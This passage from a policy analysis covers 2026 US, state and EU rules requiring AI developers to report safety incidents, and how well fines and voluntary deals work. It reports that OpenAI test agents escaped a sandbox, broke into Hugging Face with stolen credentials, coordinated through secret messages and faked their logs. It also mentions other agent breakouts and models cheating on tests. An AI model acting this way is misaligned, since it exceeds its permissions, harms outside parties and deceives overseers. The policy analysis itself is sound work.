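His letter to Anthropic was more specific. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that exporting the models no longer required a license, and that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases, including for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. It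 also cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic had added a safeguard against techniques for bypassing Fable 5's protections.

The government treated OpenAI more gently that month. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the abilities of its new GPT-5.6 models before launch, and they asked it to delay the full release. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, OpenAI agreed to release the models first to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the authorities. Citing a report in The Information, McNeal's (2026) *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* says chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

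Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and said this level of government involvement should not become permanent.

Critics called Biden's reporting requirement regulation from the start, but it is not known to have delayed any model. Under Trump, officials used a license requirement to take two models off the market and a request to hold back a third. All of this happened within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing, while officials were still designing the formal process.

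### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, at the start of August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. This is odd because the order told officials to design it "with AI developers", though companies may have contributed without seeing the result.

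At the briefing, officials said they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. A new developer cannot easily judge whether 30 days of government access is worth the trouble if it doesn't know who will handle the model or what they will test.

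Critics outside the industry wanted publication for a different reason. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* of 9 September 2026, advocacy groups told Trump that the framework had to be public and that the government should develop it transparently. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

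Officials have good reason to keep the exact questions in the cyber benchmark secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But the government could explain the procedure without revealing the questions, including how a developer applies, which agencies get access, how they protect the model and how a company can contest a decision.

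Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place. OpenAI is the clearest known participant. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which draws on an interview with Axios, Altman confirms that the government reviewed the company's Astra model and calls the process productive. He acknowledges that the review was not mandatory, but adds, "But we of course did it." Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as having a critical level of cyber ability.

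Anthropic promised in June to work with the government on future releases, so it has probably taken part, but the promise doesn't show that any review was completed. Google attended or planned to attend the August briefing, which is even weaker evidence of participation. No developer is publicly known to have refused, but a refusal could also remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether every developer is cooperating.

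### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now prefers to AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the accord calls for:

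- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking by the model itself
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed

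The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and it calls on companies to correct what they find, which the 2023 reporting duty did not. As written, the accord comes closer to the complete system of control that Julia Black describes. But each company finds and corrects problems itself and reports to its own board. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes no duty to send the reports to the government.

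Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

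Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

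Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. They may also give the promises a little legal weight, through the kind of FTC deception case Chilson had warned about. The FTC might bring such a case against a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not specify how good the auditor has to be.

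| Arrangement | Who gets the information | Can a developer decline? | Known effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS survey (January 2024) | BIS, in confidence | No | None |
| CAISI agreements (from August 2024) | CAISI, which publishes some results | Yes | OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
| Review under the June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies | Yes | None made public |
| September 2026 accord | The company's board and auditors | Yes | Too early to tell |

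### The task force

Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with three other officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

Trump's announcement gave the group no stated legal authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group has since gained at least an informal enforcement role, because its members held the December meeting where the companies agreed on their dates.

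The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter also proposes examining whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

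Federal officials are studying whether to require companies to report breaches, three years after Biden imposed a reporting duty by executive order. Breaches are a better subject for such a duty in one respect, because a breach has a date and often a victim, so a company has less room to dispute whether it happened than whether a test was "relevant". However, companies would report only after something had gone wrong, whereas BIS wanted notice before training began.

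The task force may well recommend against new duties. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal the task force would leave industry as the main manager of risk. Clayton expects officials and companies to develop the mechanisms through dialogue, and has cited how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out risk models with financial firms. His comparison leaves out the important fact that both regulators can punish a firm that does not cooperate.

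Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a more formal arrangement, an independent body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. Bloomberg could not establish whether this would be part of the June order's framework or a separate effort. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The fate of the BIS rule supports her objection, because a president can end a program that was created without Congress.

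The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. A note by the law firm Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures among the task force's jobs. Prosecutors could eventually use that guidance when deciding how to treat a company after an incident, but it creates no general duty to report.

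### Whether a developer can really say no

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting, behind closed doors, a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. He has a strong case about June, when Anthropic could not export Fable 5 without a license. The model returned to the market after officials had reviewed it and the company had made promises about future models.

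His description fits the August framework less well. No official is publicly known to have refused to clear a model under it, and OpenAI spoke well of its review. The two companies had also wanted a regular process because they considered the government's earlier reviews inconsistent. They may see volunteering more as a way to avoid another surprise like the one in June than as a concession.

Export controls are the main reason to doubt that participation is voluntary. Nearly every large developer has foreign customers, and many employ foreign nationals. If a developer declined a review and officials then became worried about its model, Commerce could restrict access to the model, as it did with Anthropic, without mentioning the refusal. Lutnick's letter ties export controls to reviews even more closely for Anthropic, which promised, when Commerce lifted the controls, to cooperate on later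 releases.

Procurement is a weaker form of pressure. The June order does not make participation a condition of federal contracts. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic showed that the government will punish a supplier that displeases it, but their dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about safety reviews. Anthropic also kept its commercial business after losing military work. A company that sells little to the government could refuse a review and lose almost nothing in federal contracts, although one hoping for large defense contracts would have more to lose.

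Reputation and habit may matter more over time. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), another law firm's note, advises developers that participation may become an industry norm. Altman's "of course" suggests that participation is already the norm at OpenAI. A developer that refused would struggle to explain why to customers, Congress or a jury if its model later helped someone attack a hospital.

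The largest American developers probably cannot refuse a review when senior officials badly want one. They face much less pressure to achieve any particular result, because nobody outside the process knows what result officials expect. In the strongest publicly known example of restraint that autumn, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues describe this as the company's own decision.

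This kind of pressure can make companies act faster than a formal rule would. Commerce got two models withdrawn at once, without a comment period, whereas BIS spent nearly a year preparing a proposal it never finished. But companies cannot plan around a standard they have not seen or check that officials treated them all alike. An administration could also be lenient with a dangerous model from a company it liked, and the public might never find out.

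The pressure also works badly on developers beyond the US government's reach. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the performance of the best American models in some areas at a fraction of their price. The US government cannot threaten Moonshot with the loss of a Pentagon contract, and American export controls do not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

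## Laws that attach penalties to reporting duties

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written reporting duties for AI developers into statutes, with fines for failing to report and for making false statements. A new president or governor cannot revoke a statute on their first day in office, the way Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. California's SB 53 was the first of the American laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to tell them.

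### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

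California's attorney general can sue a large developer for:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

The 2023 order had no equivalent of SB 53's penalty for breaking a company's own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release, but the company skips the test to beat a rival to market. The 2023 order would have required it to report only the tests it had run. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue it for breaking the framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

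The duty to follow the framework is a substantive rule, but each company writes its own framework, so whether it has to act on a dangerous test result depends on the wording it chose. A company that promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards pass a test must do so, but one that promised only to have senior managers consider the result can release the model once they have. The legislature set no minimum standard, and according to the California Assembly analysis, developers simply have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

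The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Unlike the BIS proposal, SB 53 requires no advance notice of training.

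### Why a developer may promise less

Under SB 53, a specific promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. A company can reduce that risk by deleting the promise, because the law lets it change its framework at any time. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore drop its promise of outside testing, release a model without that testing the next day, and publish its justification weeks later.

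In February 2026, in the first public dispute about compliance with SB 53, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. According to Fortune (2026), the company considered the wording ambiguous in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had used the model's safety report to clarify it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The ambiguity helped OpenAI whether or not the allegation was right, because the state would have to establish what the company had promised before it could prove a breach.

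There is some evidence that companies are promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. This can't be attributed to SB 53 alone, because competition also gives companies a reason to drop such promises, and the index does not separate the two causes.

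Publicity creates an opposing incentive, because a company that weakens its framework has to justify the change publicly, and customers and journalists can compare the framework with those of its rivals. This may deter a company from deleting a well-known promise, but it probably won't persuade one to make a new promise that could get it fined.

A legislature can remove the problem by setting a minimum itself. The EU's AI Act does this in general terms by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A provider that wrote a vaguer policy would still have those duties.

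### The four laws compared

The three state laws are close copies of one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
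| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
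| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

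In California and New York, the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still report incidents, but neither act sets a fine for not reporting, so it could stay silent at little legal risk. Its duty lacks the consequence that Coglianese's narrow definition of regulation requires.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's law in some respects. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This looks a little like licensing because the company has to file before it can operate. But the act does not require the office that receives the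 statement to examine the model, and it sets no safety test for accepting a statement. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The New York office can also write rules, such as requiring more information after an incident, and large developers pay its running costs. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither the power to write such rules nor funding from developers. If the New York office uses its powers well, its reports may become more useful than California's, even though the two laws define incidents identically.

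New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. An amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The start date for incident reports in Illinois is unclear. The National Law Review gives 1 January 2028, but the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays only the framework and the audits until 2028 and gives no later date for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists only those two duties as starting in 2028. A cautious developer would prepare to report from January 2027. The engrossed bill also let developers redact the state's copy of an audit report, but The National Law Review describes that copy as complete.

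The EU's duties for model providers are already in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duty to report serious incidents. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports come from a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognized way to show they are meeting the law. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined any model provider yet.

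### What a fine is worth to a large developer

Suppose something has gone wrong and only the company knows. It has a financial reason to report truthfully if:

chance of exposure × (fine + other losses from exposure) > cost of reporting

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would need to earn each maximum fine at that rate.

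| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000 | 8 seconds |
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| A later violation under New York's original law | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| EU, 3 percent of $40 billion in annual revenue | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

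The $40 billion figure assumes a full year at the third-quarter rate. The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's revenue, so the maximum for a fine imposed on OpenAI in 2026 would be lower.

If reporting an incident would cost the company $20 million in delayed sales, and an unreported incident had a 25 percent chance of being exposed, the company would save money by reporting only if the fine and the other losses from exposure totaled more than $80 million. California's fine would be $1 million of that, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the other losses. A $1.2 billion fine would be enough by itself even if the chance of exposure were only 2 percent, because 2 percent of $1.2 billion is $24 million, which is more than the $20 million cost of reporting.

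These are maximum fines, and a court or the Commission might impose much less. A company that hid an incident might also have committed several violations, by failing to report it, misleading the public about it and breaking its own framework. In California, the fines for all three could total up to $3 million, which is less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

The cost of reporting can also be far below $20 million. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so customers may never learn of them. The company has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company submit a one-page confidential filing. But officials can share the reports with other parts of government, including federal agencies. After Commerce took two Anthropic models off the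 market in June 2026, a developer might fear this sharing more than the filing itself.

The chance of exposure varies even more than the cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a model attacks another company, the victim may notice and go public, but if it escapes its test environment and harms nobody, perhaps only a few employees will know. The threat of a fine is therefore weakest for near misses, the incidents officials most need companies to report.

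Lawsuits and a damaged reputation with customers and investors can hurt a company far more than the fine. A company that hides a serious incident may face claims from the victim, from customers who relied on its safety statements, and from investors it misled about its risks. SB 53 leaves all of these claims intact. But disclosing an incident can also lead to lawsuits and lost sales, so only the extra losses from concealment give a company a reason to report.

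### Whether the summer 2026 incidents were reportable

OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model could hack. According to KQED, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox's only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

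The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems. Hugging Face detected more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

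Evaluators from METR later found that the models had coordinated. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

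In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered the evaluation condition arguably met because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the incident.

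Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better than KQED's, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. KQED takes the simpler view that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The faked logs strengthen the case that the incident was reportable, because an agent that falsifies its own record is deceiving its monitors. The condition about catastrophic risk also looks easier to meet than it did in July. It requires only evidence of increased risk, and the law lists escape from a developer's control as one route to catastrophe. Hundreds of agents had escaped and coordinated an attack. A lawyer could still argue that an attack to steal test answers is far less serious than one that causes 50 deaths.

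State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings came out later that month, but the office is not known to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

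SB 53 also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta that summer, according to Mission Local. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken out of their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed unauthorized access by its own agents. Much less is public about whether the Claude models deceived Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check the official view against the statute as they can for OpenAI.

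Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the public anyway. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Voluntary disclosure therefore worked better than the law in these cases, but it was incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The newer state laws would not have changed the result. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but their laws would not have required anyone to report this incident. The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering it, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving their model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time of the attack.

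### What followed the disclosures

State officials mostly turned to older laws. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter from 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack.

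Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the state is investigating whether OpenAI's safety failures violated Alabama's consumer protection laws. OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would give a technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings.

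California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask a developer for more than the basic report. Alabama's attorney general could demand documents, even though the state has no comparable frontier AI law. BIS's proposed rule was better than SB 53 in this respect because officials could have sent detailed follow-up questions. SB 53 carries a larger fine than the proposed rule but requires a much less informative report.

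California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation into the hack. His office had already acted quickly under other laws. In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images generated by its Grok chatbot, and by February Bonta was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

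No lawsuit or fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and there is no public count of incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymized, combined figures starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

A count of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that companies had failed to report one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report.

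Only the companies that disclosed incidents faced letters, subpoenas and investigations. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. This makes reporting less attractive in the calculation above. A wider legal duty to report could reduce the unfairness, because companies that stayed silent would also face a risk.

The damage to OpenAI does not seem to have been crippling, since it earned its $10 billion in the same quarter as the disclosure. It might have earned more without the hack, but bad publicity alone seems to be a limited deterrent for a company whose sales are growing fast.

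### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

In the statement Engadget quotes, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's internal security.

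This would be an improvement, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. It would require companies to act as well as disclose. But the definition closely matches the incident OpenAI had just suffered. According to KQED, another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's definition might not cover a similar escape that compromised nobody's confidential information.

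Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test of whether an incident would change officials' understanding of the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. They argue that a law should not make a company prove deception or increased catastrophic risk before it sends a report, since the report is meant to help officials find out.

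A duty to report every attempt by a model to cheat could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports for a wide range of events and more burdensome disclosures only for a narrower set. For less urgent events, companies could combine and anonymize reports and file them periodically. This seems workable, because only a handful of companies would have to file.

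They also point out that if a company must submit every risk assessment it makes but the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to make fewer. SB 53's quarterly summaries have some of this weakness. A company's framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, but this limits the problem only if the company has promised to assess them thoroughly.

Newsom took a similar step in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols, sometimes by working together. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend legal changes, including ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

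The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the agencies' recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, independent checks throughout training and deployment, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies. State standards would directly address the companies' incentive to promise less.

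For now these steps are pre-regulatory, like most of Biden's 2023 order. Newsom's agencies met their deadline within about two days, but only the legislature can change the definition of an incident or raise the $1 million fine. Eight days before the recommendations came out, Scott Singer and colleagues defended SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They agreed, however, that California had to ensure officials received enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events provided such evidence, but it came from the companies, Hugging Face and outside evaluators, not from reports under SB 53.

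### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at curbing state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

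The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation can override a state law, and the order was a president's instruction to agencies. To override a state law, Trump needed action by a court, Congress or an agency with the necessary legal authority.

The Justice Department could argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that applied to pork from farms in other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). A First Amendment challenge looks more promising. The order singled out laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosures, and the Ninth Circuit had already ruled against two California reporting laws. SB 53's requirement that companies publish their approach to catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to this challenge than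 its requirement that they report the date and facts of an incident.

The FCC route is legally doubtful because Congress created the commission to regulate communications by wire and radio, not the safety of software. The FCC had already raised the possibility of overriding state AI laws in a notice of inquiry that September. A week after Trump signed the order, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in a letter, which his office described in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The FCC is not known to have adopted a standard that displaces SB 53, and no court is known to have blocked any of the three state laws.

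The threat to broadband money could have worked faster because it did not depend on winning a lawsuit, but it did not stop these states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the following July.

The state laws allow for a federal reporting system. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it violates SB 53, and California can fine the developer. New York has a similar provision and requires a copy of each federal report. If Trump's task force recommends a federal duty to report breaches, both states could accept it as a substitute and still penalize a large developer that ignored it.

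## What reporting rules have changed in other industries

Nobody can yet tell whether reporting duties have changed what AI developers do. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, the answers to its survey stayed confidential, and the state laws are too new. Other industries have had reporting duties for decades, and economists have studied several of them closely.

The best studies compare organizations that had to report with similar ones that did not, before and after the requirement began. If the two groups followed similar trends beforehand and diverged afterward, the requirement is the likely cause. These studies generally find improvements of roughly 6 to 33 percent when reports are published. There is much less evidence that reports change anything when only a regulator sees them.

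### Toxic chemicals

The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, certain facilities must report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water or soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the number of listed chemicals at 581. The inventory itself doesn't limit releases.

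Releases reported to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some scholars have argued that the inventory did more to reduce toxic pollution than any of the EPA's conventional rules, and at a fraction of the cost. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first published it in 1989.

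It is much harder to show that publication caused the fall. Most facilities had not reported their releases before the inventory, and exempt facilities still report nothing, so researchers lack both a starting point and a comparison group. Congress also tightened other pollution laws during those years.

Part of the reported fall may not be real. Suppose a plant must report a solvent if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year, and it uses 10,500 pounds and releases 4,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it can stop reporting, and the database shows a fall of 4,000 pounds even though the real fall is probably about 230. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) examined how such thresholds distort conclusions drawn from the data. A plant can also report less because it changed how it estimates releases, switched to an unlisted chemical or had lower sales that year. For *Are toxics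 release inventory reductions real?* (1998), researchers telephoned facilities to ask what explained their figures.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that the EPA had praised the program without properly evaluating its effects. The EPA had also lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100 in 2001, which would have increased reported releases even if actual releases stayed the same.

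### Drinking water

The evidence from drinking water is stronger. Since 1998, American community water systems have had to report every year on their water quality, including any violations of federal limits. Systems with up to 500 customers only have to provide the report on request, while larger ones have to publish it, usually in a newspaper. Systems with at least 10,000 customers have to mail the report to their customers.

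In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead used these differences to test the policy. They matched systems with similar characteristics and past violations but different requirements, and followed them from 1990 to 2001. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least four years. Mailing the reports may have helped a little more than publishing them, but that result was less robust. In an earlier study of Massachusetts alone, Bennear and Olmstead estimated that mailed reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

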